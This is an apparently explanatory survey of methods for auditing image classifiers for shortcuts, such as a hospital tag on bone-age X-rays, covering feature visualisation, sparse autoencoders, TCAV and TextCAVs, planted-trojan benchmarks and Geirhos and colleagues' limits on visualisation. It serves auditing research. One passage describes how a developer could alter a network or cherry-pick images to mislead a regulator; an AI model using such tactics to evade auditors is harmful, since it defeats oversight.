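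Researchers trained a small network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. Each image also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, chosen so that their number gave no clue to the class. In the trained network, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to red and blue pixels and a negative one to green. The image patches that activated this output most contained only the other colours, so anyone relying on them would miss the green pixel, the only feature that distinguishes the classes. The patches that activated it least showed the green pixel. The researchers selected these patches from existing images rather than synthesising them, but the same reasoning applies to activation maximisation.

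Larger classifiers behave similarly. For each channel or neuron in the last layer, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. In ResNet-50, a random patch reduced the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, while the patch that activated the channel least reduced it to 0.03. Many channels seemed to use the absence of features to tell similar classes apart. One responded to features of border collies and became less active when the photograph showed features of Leonbergers, another dog breed.

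A classifier can also use the absence of a property as a shortcut. The researchers trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. During training, they penalised one classifier for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It then correctly identified 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one. It had apparently learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of cancer. When they penalised this as well, accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose to 43%, still far below the 88% without one.

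To reveal such absences, minimisation has to target the value before the activation function, which in many networks replaces negative values with zero. After that step, a unit that the tag strongly suppresses looks the same as one that is merely inactive. Minimisation shows a unit's strongest suppressor and may miss weaker ones, just as maximisation may miss properties that activate the unit more weakly.

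### Combinations of units

If the network spreads the tag over many units, the natural target is a direction v, with activation v · h. Searching all directions would cover everything that a linear probe could detect in the layer. But there are infinitely many directions, and the table shows that even simple pairs of channels are too many to search, so the analyst needs a way to choose which directions to test.

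A sparse autoencoder chooses directions by compressing the activations. Developers train it on the activations that a large set of images produces:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here f is a list of feature activations, usually much longer than h, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first part of the loss penalises differences between the original activations and the reconstruction ĥ. The second part penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder tends to describe each image with a few features. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and the analyst can run a separate search for each feature.

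Even a search of every feature could miss the tag, because the autoencoder may not have a feature for it. If its training images had no tags, training would not have led it to learn one. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so a weak trace of the tag could be lost in the error. If tags and young bones always appear together, the autoencoder may also combine them into one feature. Suppose they change the activations by equal amounts in two perpendicular directions. Two separate features with activations of 1 add 2 to the penalty (before multiplying by λ), while a single feature for the combination adds only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single feature, and its picture could show both tags and young bones without showing which one affects the answer.

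Like a unit, a feature can encode a property that the classifier doesn't use. In the last layer, the analyst can check this by taking the dot product of the feature's direction and w_c − w_d, which gives the feature's effect on the difference between the logits for c and d. It is also unclear how much the autoencoder adds. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's activity about as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

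### Starting from the property: concept vectors and TCAV

When the property already has a name, the analyst can look for one direction in the network's activations that represents it and measure how the output changes along that direction. This avoids having to work out what thousands of units respond to. Been Kim and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors).

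The analyst first collects X-rays with tags and a comparison set without them, then runs both sets through the network and records the activations h at a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets with the rule v · h + b > 0. Its weights v, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector, which points from the untagged side to the tagged side. So far, the method is the same as a linear probe.

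The next step is to measure how the logit for class c changes when the activations move slightly along v:

S_c(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ z_c(h(x) + εv) − z_c(h(x)) ] / ε = ∇z_c(h(x)) · v

This is the directional derivative. For example, if the gradient at one image is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6), the derivative is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so moving towards "tag" raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of class c images with a positive derivative. If 80 of 100 pre-puberty images have one, the score is 0.8. The analyst repeats the procedure with different comparison sets and fits vectors to arbitrary sets of images. The score counts as evidence only if it differs reliably from the scores of those vectors.

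Unlike a probe, the derivative can show that a property is encoded but not used. In the network with two activations, the tag raised h₁ and lowered h₂, while every logit depended on their sum. The derivative along a concept vector in the direction (1, −1) is zero, which correctly indicates that the logits don't use the tag.

But the result depends on how well the vector represents the property. Suppose all the tagged examples show young bones and none of the untagged ones do. In the same network, young bones change the activations by (1, 1) and the tag changes them by (1, −1), so the two sets differ by (2, 0). The fitted vector could then be (1, 0), which gives a positive derivative for every image. The TCAV score would be 1 even though the classifier ignores the tag. A probe trained on such examples fails for the same reason.

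Matching the bones in the two sets doesn't fully solve this, because the vector that best detects a property can still differ from the change that the property causes. A linear classifier gives more weight to activations that vary little within each set, because they separate the sets more reliably. If h₁ has four times the variance of h₂ and they vary independently, the best separating direction is proportional to (0.25, −1) instead of (1, −1). The derivative in that direction is negative, which wrongly suggests that the tag lowers the logit.

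The score also counts only the sign of each derivative, not its size. In the last layer, the gradient is w_c for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1 (unless the derivative is exactly zero), however small the effect. If the tag raises all five logits equally, all five scores can be 1 while the classifier's answer stays the same. Reporting the size of the derivative of a logit difference is better.

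A derivative describes the effect of only a very small change in the activations, whereas a real tag may change them a lot. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports a single vector that produced four different behaviours in language models when added at four different strengths. In an image classifier, too, a direction that seems to represent the tag close to one image's activations may have a different effect further away.

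An analyst who can paste tags onto X-rays to make matched examples can also test reliance on the tag more directly, by comparing the classifier's answers with and without it. Concept vectors are more useful for properties that are hard to edit, such as the type of scanner.

### TextCAVs: building the vector from words

Collecting examples takes work, especially for a long list of possible shortcuts. TextCAVs (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) needs only a text description, such as "an X-ray with a hospital tag". It uses a vision-language model such as CLIP, which turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings.

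The analyst runs a set of unlabelled images through both CLIP and the classifier, recording each image's CLIP embedding e and its classifier activations h. A linear map M, fitted to these pairs, predicts h from e. The method also fits a map in the other direction and penalises both maps when applying one after the other doesn't recover the original vector. The analyst then runs the description through CLIP's text encoder and applies M to the result, which gives a concept vector without any tagged X-rays. Finally, the analyst computes the directional derivative along this vector, as in TCAV. Once the map is fitted, each new description takes little compute, so an analyst can test thousands.

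Many of these descriptions will have large derivatives for good reasons. A bone-age classifier should be sensitive to growth plates. A reference model, trained for the same task without the suspected shortcut, helps to separate these from the unusual ones:

D(concept) = S_suspect(concept) − S_reference(concept)

Suppose the derivative for "growth plate" is 1.8 in the suspect classifier and 1.7 in the reference, and the derivative for "hospital tag" is 0.9 in the suspect and 0.1 in the reference. Growth plates rank first if the analyst looks only at the suspect classifier, but the tag differs more between the two classifiers, by 0.8 against 0.1. Before comparing the derivatives, the analyst has to put them on a common scale, because one network may produce larger logits than the other. Nicolson and colleagues tried TextCAVs on photographs and chest X-rays, and it was also entered in a competition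 to identify planted features.

Like TCAV, TextCAVs can produce vectors that mix properties. If tags and young bones often appear together in the images used to fit M, the vector for "tag" may point partly towards young bones, and a classifier that ignores tags may appear sensitive to them. TextCAVs can also miss a real shortcut if CLIP doesn't distinguish the property, which is plausible for a type of scanner, or if the images contain too few examples for M to place it correctly. If the classifier used as the reference was trained on the same hospital's unmasked X-rays, it would probably learn to use the tag too, and subtracting its derivative would remove the evidence. To test for the tag, a better reference would be a classifier trained on the same X-rays with everything outside the hand and wrist masked.

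## Do these searches find features known to be in the network?

If a search of an ordinary classifier produces no picture of a tag, either the classifier does not rely on the tag or the search missed it. Nobody can count the misses, because nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary classifier relies on. Researchers therefore plant an association in a network through training, so they know what a search should find. The "MGH" tag on the pre-puberty X-rays is one planted feature. In the benchmarks, planted features are called trojans, a term from computer security.

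### Twelve planted features in one network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 features in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each feature pushed the network's answer towards one target class.

| Type | Planted features | Share of images the feature moved to its target class |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (a small picture in the image) | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
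| Style (a texture across the whole image) | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

The researchers then tried nine methods of synthesising images that might reveal these features. Four were versions of feature visualisation. They maximised either the logit of the target class or units in the last layer before the logits, and drew the image with either the Fourier parameterisation or a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The other five looked for something to add to real photographs that would make the network classify them as the target class. One of these, SNAFUE, synthesised patches and searched a library of about 265,000 real images for those that produced the most similar activations in the network.

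Each method produced 100 images per feature and kept the best ten. A hundred people then looked at each method's images and chose, for each feature, which of eight options the images resembled. The wrong options had similar colours or meanings to the right one. Guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

The best single method scored 49%, according to *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a report on a later contest using the same network. None of the methods worked for styles in general. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best result, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

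The results depended heavily on how the program drew the image. Two of the methods maximised the same logit, but the one that used a CPPN was among the best on average, while the one that used the Fourier parameterisation was among the worst. An auditor who had tried only the Fourier method might have concluded that little could be learned from the logit.

Pictures of inner units helped people less than pictures of the target logit. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks usually recognise a feature through several units together, and that pictures of many units include distracting material. Their way of choosing units may also have contributed. They doubled each unit's activation on ordinary photographs and kept the ten units that raised the target logit most on average. Doubling an activation h with weight w adds w × h to the logit. A fork detector with a weight of 2 and an activation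 of 3 on one photograph in a thousand would add only 0.006 on average. A unit with a weight of 0.1 and a constant activation of 1 would add 0.1, so it would rank above the fork detector. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a search of all 2,048 units would work. Some of the inner-unit searches also failed and returned plain grey images.

SNAFUE can miss a planted patch even when the patch is in its library of real images. In a separate test, the researchers added the four planted patches to the library, and SNAFUE put the right patch among its top ten images in only two of the four cases.

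### Why 49% is not a sensitivity

A test's sensitivity is how often it flags a model that relies on the property. The 49% is not a sensitivity, so it does not show that feature search finds about half of all shortcuts.

Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. If a share k of the people recognised the feature and the others guessed at random, the share of correct answers would be k + (1 − k)/8, so a score of 49% would mean that about 42% recognised the feature. But the guesses may not have been random. One method, TABOR, produced images that looked essentially like noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise sometimes happened to look more like the right option than the wrong ones.

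Every survey question also had a correct option, and nobody could answer "none of these", so participants could assume there was something to find. All the images came from a network with planted features, so the survey can't measure a false alarm rate. An auditor looking at pictures from a bone-age classifier, by contrast, has to decide whether they show any shortcut at all.

Very different results can also produce the same average over people and features. If 49% of people recognised each feature and the rest spread their answers evenly over the wrong options, the most popular answer would be right for all 12 features, and a panel of viewers would have a sensitivity of 100%. If instead 98% recognised six of the features and nobody recognised the other six, the average would still be 49%, but the panel would miss half of the features however many people joined it. The failure on styles suggests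 that the real results are closer to the second case.

All 12 features were in one network trained on photographs, so even a perfect score would not show how well the methods work on a network with a different design trained on X-rays.

### Naming a feature without a list of options

The 2024 competition included a harder test, in which the network also had four secret planted features, all natural objects. Entrants knew the target classes but had to name the objects without a list to choose from, so a lucky guess was unlikely.

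| Method | Correct out of four | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | 4 | None |
| RFLA-Gen2 | 4 | None |
| Prototype Generation | 3 | Christmas tree (for potted plant) |
| FEUD | 3 | Basket (for carrot) |
| SNAFUE | 1 | Barrel (for carrot), white dog (for chair), boxing gloves (for potted plant) |

Two of the five entries named all four objects, and the five together got 15 of 20 answers right. One of the two, TextCAVs, works from text descriptions and does not synthesise images. The other, RFLA-Gen2, trains an image generator to draw patches that change the network's output. Both compared the altered network with an unaltered one, which an auditor of a bone-age classifier may not have.

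The wrong guesses show why the comparison helps. The carrot's target class was "drum", and a barrel looks like a drum. The potted plant's target class was "punching bag", which people associate with boxing gloves. These searches seem to have found ordinary features of the class instead of the planted one. Prototype Generation, a form of activation maximisation with weak regularisers, had the same problem. Maximising the logit tended to hide planted features behind stronger natural ones. Maximising cosine similarity instead reduced the problem but did not remove it.

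The competition also had a public part, in which entrants tried to beat the 49% on the original 12 features, and RFLA-Gen2 set a new record. Casper and colleagues conclude that, across the two studies, several methods had helped people find all the patches and natural objects, but styles remained hard to find. A hospital tag resembles a patch, but the type of scanner is probably more like a style, since it can affect the whole image. Success with patches is therefore a poor guide to whether a search would reveal the type of scanner.

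### Can a visualisation reveal that something was never learned?

A developer who says that a classifier ignores tags is claiming that something is missing from the network. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this kind of claim directly. They trained three networks on photographs, leaving out a different class for each (backpacks, academic gowns and Welsh springer spaniels), and checked whether pictures from these networks looked different from pictures from normally trained ones.

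The comparison used 12 reference ResNet-50s, trained in the same way from different random starts, and 24 altered networks. For each network and each of 50 photographs, the researchers made pictures with five methods. Four were attribution methods, which produce a heat map of the pixels that seem to have influenced the answer. The fifth, called caricatures, is a form of feature visualisation. It starts with the activations h(x) that a photograph x produces in some layer, and searches for

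x* = argmax over x′ of [ h(x′) · h(x) ]

with regularisation. The resulting image exaggerates what the layer responded to in the photograph.

The researchers then calculated an anomaly score:

A = (average distance from the suspect network's picture to the reference pictures) / (average distance between reference pictures)

The distance approximates how different two images look to a person. A method flagged a network if the network's average score was higher than that of every reference network. This rule would falsely flag a normal network about 8% of the time, because a thirteenth normal network scored the same way would have about a one in 13 chance of getting the highest score.

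| Alteration | Networks | Flagged by caricatures | Flagged by each attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that clearly changed accuracy or robustness | 10 | 10 | 9–10 |
| A planted backdoor | 6 | 6 | 1–4 |
| A spurious cue (the class number printed in the corner) | 4 | 1 | 1–4 |
| One class missing | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No method flagged any of the networks with a missing class, although these networks misclassified every image of that class. With other distance measures, two of the attribution methods flagged one of the three networks, but caricatures still flagged none. The printed class number is more like a hospital tag, and caricatures flagged only one of the four networks trained with it.

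A weakness of the missing-class test is that it used 50 photographs drawn at random from 1,000 classes, so there was only about a 5% chance that any of them came from the missing class. A network trained without photographs of backpacks may well process a photograph of a goldfish normally. A second experiment addressed this by comparing photographs from the missing class with other photographs. If caricatures reveal that a class is missing, the anomaly score should be higher for photographs from that class. Across the three networks and seven layers, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing.

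Denain and Steinhardt think the missing class hardly changed the features the network learned, because classes share most of their features. A network can learn about straps and fabric from other photographs. Similarly, a bone-age classifier trained on images without tags may still have units that respond to letters or bright rectangles, and the pictures from those units could look much like those from a classifier that uses tags.

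Maximising the "backpack" logit might still reveal the gap, since that logit was never trained on a correct example and its picture might look odd. Denain and Steinhardt leave visualisations that need no starting photograph to future work. They also describe their tests as deliberately easy, because the reference networks differed only in their random starts. Failing such a test is therefore strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough, though passing it means little.

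### Tags, stripes and blur on X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues, whose study supplied the tag example, came closest to medical practice but did not test activation maximisation. They tested attribution, concept vectors (using TCAV) and training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced the network's error on a given image. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of dogs, and gave one class in each dataset a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They used their spurious score to separate the classifiers that relied on this added signal from those that did not, so they could compare the two groups.

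Each heat map for a tagged hand X-ray was scored on how closely it matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Maps from classifiers that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the attribution method, but maps from classifiers that ignored it still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. With the simplest method, the two scores were close, at 0.65 and 0.56 respectively. The heat maps seem to highlight the tag partly because it stands out in the image. For blur, even maps from classifiers that relied on it scored only 0.13 to 0.21.

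They also defined a false alarm measure, which compares the heat maps that the two kinds of classifier produce for the same tagged image. The more similar the maps are, the more easily a user could wrongly conclude that a normal classifier uses the tag. On hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.51 and 0.68. The measure shows how similar the maps are, not how often someone reaches a wrong conclusion, so it isn't a false alarm rate.

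TCAV, which uses concept vectors, did better. It indicated reliance on the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them by name, and it gave no false alarms for the normal classifiers, but it performed poorly on blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, the scores showed no sign of a problem.

Training-point ranking also depended on the user knowing what to look for. If the user chose a tagged image, more of the top-ranked training images had tags when the classifier relied on tags, but an untagged image gave no such clue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) presents a newer method that also maps which pixels of a training image mattered, and its test likewise starts from images that contain the planted patch.

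In a further experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. Those who did not know gave the unreliable classifiers a median rating of 3 with every explanation method, so no method led them to clearly reject these classifiers. Among those who knew, only TCAV lowered the median to 2. People who knew about the risk but saw only the classifier's predictions gave the unreliable classifiers a median of 4, higher than the 3 they gave normal ones.

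### Newer tests

More recent benchmarks use automated testing. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) tests an AI agent on 130 models built to rely on known attributes, such as colour, material or background. The agent suggests an attribute, generates or edits images to test it, and revises its suggestion if the model's scores don't match. This method tests the model's outputs and does not search for what its units respond to.

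Ten additional models each relied on two attributes. Five gave a high score only when both were present (for example, a wooden bench on a beach), and the agent found both attributes in four of them. The other five gave a high score when either was present, and the agent found both in only one. Li and colleagues think it probably stopped after finding the first. An auditor who finds a tag could also stop there and overlook a blur. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an outdated language model, so a current agent might do better. The models are also simpler than real classifiers, because the researchers built in the reliance by combining an object detector with an attribute detector instead of training a network to learn it.

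The largest programme of this kind tested whether detectors could recognise networks with planted features that the detectors' developers had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on this work for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a network's behaviour to the input that causes it, so this result is encouraging for searches that optimise an input. But methods that worked for one kind of AI often failed for another, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work.

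Other researchers look for shortcuts that nobody has named in advance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy, which groups heat maps from many images to reveal different ways a classifier reaches its answers. SpRAy worked less well when features were complex or when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the class. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a language model rates 120 sparse-autoencoder features from chest X-rays by how likely they are to be shortcuts, without labels for chest drains.

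None of these newer studies repeats the 2023 survey with recent visualisation methods such as *VITAL*. The 49% figure therefore applies to older methods. Newer ones might raise it, unless their regularisers also remove the planted feature.

### Are planted features easier to find than real shortcuts?

Casper and colleagues warn that planted features may be much easier to find than real faults, because planting tends to create a strong association. If so, the benchmarks overstate how well these methods would find a weak shortcut that a classifier learned by accident. Real shortcuts may also be harder to separate from legitimate features. A planted fork is unrelated to its target class, cicadas, whereas a chest drain usually appears in patients who have had a collapsed lung.

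Weak effects were not the main difficulty within the benchmark, though. The styles were the hardest features to find, even though they changed the network's answer in 82–100% of images. Among the secret objects, four of the five entries named the chair, which had the weakest effect (17.6%), while only three named the potted plant, which had the strongest (40%). There are few cases here, and none involves a very weak feature, but they suggest that a small, recognisable object is easier to find than a change across the whole image, even if the object affects the answer less.

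Unlike most of the people in these experiments, an auditor looking for a hospital tag knows what the tag looks like, and so can test a concept vector for it instead of having to name a few ambiguous strokes. TCAV helped only people who knew about the possible signal, which suggests that this knowledge is an advantage. A low score for naming unknown features may therefore understate how well a search for one named property would work.

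But knowing what to look for can increase false alarms. If a viewer wrongly sees a tag in one picture in a thousand, a search that produces 36,864 pictures would lead to about 37 false sightings. To estimate how many false sightings to expect, the viewer would have to look at pictures from classifiers known to ignore the tag, without knowing which classifier each picture came from.

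## Do the synthesised images show how the network treats real ones?

Even when a viewer correctly recognises a tag in a synthesised image, the classifier may respond differently to tags in real X-rays. The search can raise a logit through any combination of activations, including ones that no real X-ray would produce. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in an ordinary photograph classifier and worked out how much anyone could learn from a search that always found the true maximum.

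### Comparing activations layer by layer

The test applied Olah and colleagues' feature visualisation method to InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues chose class logits because nobody disputes what these should respond to. If the synthesised image for the "cat" logit shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do, including any that respond to paws or fur.

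They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. They then recorded the activations in the network's 138 layers and sub-layers. To compare two images at one layer, they ranked the layer's activations by size for each image and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. This is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Averaging over many pairs of images gave three numbers per layer: s_same for two photographs of the same class, s_diff for photographs of different classes, and s_vis for a visualisation and a photograph of its class. The final score places s_vis on a scale set by the other two:

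score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A score of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. It rose in the last third, but some rise is hard to avoid there because the search maximises a logit that depends directly on the last activations. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. They object because it should match photographs in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, and it didn't.

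The scale magnifies small differences. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) compared InceptionV1's activations for photographs with the average activations of a class. The correlation was 0.50 for photographs of that class and 0.40 for others, so the full scale from 0 to 1 covered a difference in correlation of only 0.1. The difference would probably be even smaller for hand X-rays, because hands at seven and fifteen look much more alike than a cat and a pizza do.

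Visualisations look very different from photographs, so the low scores might only reflect unfamiliar input. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with photographs of objects outside the network's classes. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar object produced more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph of its class did. The unfamiliarity of a new object therefore doesn't explain the low scores, though visualisations may be much more unfamiliar than these photographs.

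A high score would not prove that a picture correctly shows what a unit or logit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass, with a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, even though the unit ignores cows. A picture of a young hand with a tag would also pass, even if the logit depended on only one of the two. A picture of a tag alone would probably fail, because real X-rays also activate the units that respond to bones, yet it would show the shortcut most clearly. A low score is a good reason to doubt that a picture represents typical X-rays, but a weaker reason to ignore a tag that appears in it.

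### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Knowing where a country's highest and lowest points are doesn't tell anyone the height of a town between them. Geirhos and colleagues' theorem applies this idea to units. Let f(x) be the activation for image x, with every pixel value and every activation scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect search, run once to maximise and once to minimise, gives

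Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

A decoder D is any rule for predicting the activation at every other image from these four items. It could be a formula or a person looking at the two pictures. One rule is always available, which is to guess halfway between f_min and f_max, and its error never exceeds (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem states that for every decoder D and every function f in a given family, the family contains a function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

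max over x of | f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x) | ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

So no rule has a smaller worst-case error than the halfway guess. This holds for black boxes (functions we know nothing about), neural networks, and networks that minimise the average error on some distribution of data.

The proof needs only two activation functions of one variable. Let x be the contrast of a hospital tag, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (bright white). The first function stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises linearly to 1. The second rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays there. Both have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1. (Giving the flat stretches a very slight upward slope makes these the only extremes.) A perfect search would therefore return the same two images for both functions. At half contrast, however, the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction based on the images is wrong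 by at least 0.5 for one of them. The images aren't even enough to tell whether the activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum. If a hospital prints its tags at half contrast, one classifier ignores them and the other responds fully.

A neural network can represent either function with a single ReLU, as ReLU(2x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x), so knowing that f is a neural network doesn't help. Knowing that f never falls as x rises doesn't help either, because that is true of both functions.

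Knowing that the function is convex improves the guarantee, but not enough to predict the activation accurately. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, which excludes the second function. But the first function and the straight line f(x) = x are both convex, have the same extremes and differ by 0.5 at half contrast. Any prediction there is therefore wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them.

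The exceptions are very simple functions. If f is constant, its maximum and minimum are equal, and that value determines f. If f is affine (a straight line) in one variable, two points determine it. The maximum and minimum are not enough for affine functions of two variables. For example, x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum at (0, 1) and a maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. This counterexample depends on the limits on pixel values. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could make affine functions recoverable. The earlier search on a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ is an example, since it stopped at (3, 4), the function's weights.

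There is a partial exception when the analyst knows that f has a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply it can change. If the slope in the tag example can't exceed 1.2, the activation at quarter contrast is at most 0.3, so it must be closer to the minimum. Once the limit reaches 2, both original functions are possible and the guarantee disappears. Image classifiers are usually far too steep for this to help, as adversarial examples show.

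### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every function in a family. For each unit that a viewer interprets correctly, another possible unit has the same pictures and would mislead the viewer. The proof does not show how often training produces such misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues call this an open problem, though they note that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn.

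People do learn something from synthesised images. Participants in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) saw images that strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They did better than chance with synthesised images, and about as well on randomly chosen units as on units hand-picked as easy to interpret. But one of the two photographs always activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly, which made the task easier than predicting the unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

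An auditor's question about the tag is also narrower than the one the theorem addresses. Both functions in the example respond to a bright tag, and the pictures correctly show this. They don't show how the classifier responds to fainter tags. The theorem doesn't conflict with the competition results, in which some searches identified every secret planted object, but it does undermine any claim that a tag missing from the two extreme images therefore has no effect. More images don't restore the guarantee, because two simple functions can share their ten highest peaks and still differ near them.

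Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets have the same weakness, since two models can perform identically on a test set and differ on the next image. They are right that a test set can't guarantee how a model will treat every image. But testing a classifier on a random sample of patients lets us estimate how often it errs on similar patients, which we can't do from the maximum of a logit.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested their theory's prediction that units closer to straight-line functions should be easier to interpret. For 84 units, they started from real photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction during the search. People interpreted units better when the gradient turned less in the first steps (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability). A second measure, based on the whole path, showed no relationship with interpretability, and Geirhos and colleagues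 treat the evidence as preliminary.

### When the developer has an interest in the result

A network's developer can alter its visualisations without altering its ordinary behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues therefore conclude that feature visualisation is not a reliable way for a third party, such as a regulator, to audit a network it did not train. Running the search independently doesn't solve this, because the alteration is in the network itself. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that most developers act in good faith and that an auditor could easily detect a known form of manipulation, but they expect new forms to replace it.

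A developer who submits only the pictures can mislead more easily by choosing among them. The pictures depend on the regulariser, the starting noise and the number of steps, so a developer could try many settings and submit only images that show no tags. Even honest researchers choose partly by eye. For one figure, Geirhos and colleagues stopped the searches after between 6 and 512 steps, depending on which image looked best, and said there was no principled rule for this. A regulator who accepts visualisations at all would need to fix these settings in advance.

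### Exploration, real images and weaker priors

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using the method to suggest what a network might respond to, and other methods to confirm it. They also recommend always showing real images alongside the synthesised ones, but warn that a network's maker can manipulate which real images activate a unit most.

Real images are often more informative than synthesised ones. In *Exemplary Natural Images*, people who saw a single real image for each unit chose correctly 73% of the time, and more reference images raised this to 91%. Synthesised images did worse in all four conditions. The two kinds of image can also agree. *Probing the Probes* found that synthesised images for concept vectors such as "boat" and "horse" were consistent with the real images that best matched those vectors. Agreement would prove little about the tag, though, because all the tagged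 X-rays also show young bones.

Tagade and Rumbelow, who responded to an early version of Geirhos and colleagues' study, tried to make visualisations activate the network more naturally by adjusting pixels directly instead of using the Fourier parameterisation, and by penalising fine detail only lightly. Casper and colleagues describe this as a very weak prior. Across 11 classes in InceptionV1, the resulting images had an average correlation of 0.56 with the class average, compared with 0.50 for real photographs of the class. A synthesised image can match the average more closely than real photographs do because each photograph has its own background and other peculiarities, which the average smooths out.

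Part of this success comes from tuning. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of random transformations on the goldfish class and kept the one with the highest correlation. The improvement carried over to the 11 test classes, which didn't include goldfish, but it was measured by the same kind of correlation they had optimised. The winning combination rotates the image by up to 180 degrees and shifts it by up to half its width, far more than in Olah and colleagues' version. This makes the search even less likely to find a tag that matters only when it is upright and in one corner.

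Tagade and Rumbelow's case study follows the advice to explore first and confirm afterwards. The image for "academic gown" in a ResNet-18 showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns less well on darker-skinned people. On photographs from the internet, it recognised 72.5% of gowns on lighter-skinned people and 60% on darker-skinned people. With only about 50 photographs in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The evidence for their second prediction was stronger. The image for "mortarboard" showed much less of a face, so they predicted that a visible face would make the network more likely to choose "academic gown". Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. They concede that they have no proof that such images will always be informative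 and no solution to deliberate manipulation.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a real image x₀ and penalises changes in the activations of a chosen layer ℓ:

x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λ ‖h_ℓ(x) − h_ℓ(x₀)‖ ]

With a moderate λ, the synthesised images correlated with real images of the class even more closely than the real images correlated with one another. But images that passed this check could still be poor explanations. When the researchers maximised the "school bus" logit starting from a photograph of an iguana, features of a bus appeared, although the network had detected nothing bus-like in the original. So they added a heat map to hide changes in regions that didn't affect the logit in the original image. In a test where guessing would score 50%, people predicted a unit's response correctly 58.4% of the time with these images and 55.9% with real ones, with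 standard errors of about 5 points.

They also warn that exposing a shortcut may require an image that departs from the original, which the penalty discourages. If the search started from an untagged X-ray, the penalty would increase with every activation that a new tag changes. Starting from a tagged X-ray seems more promising, since the search could exaggerate the existing tag.

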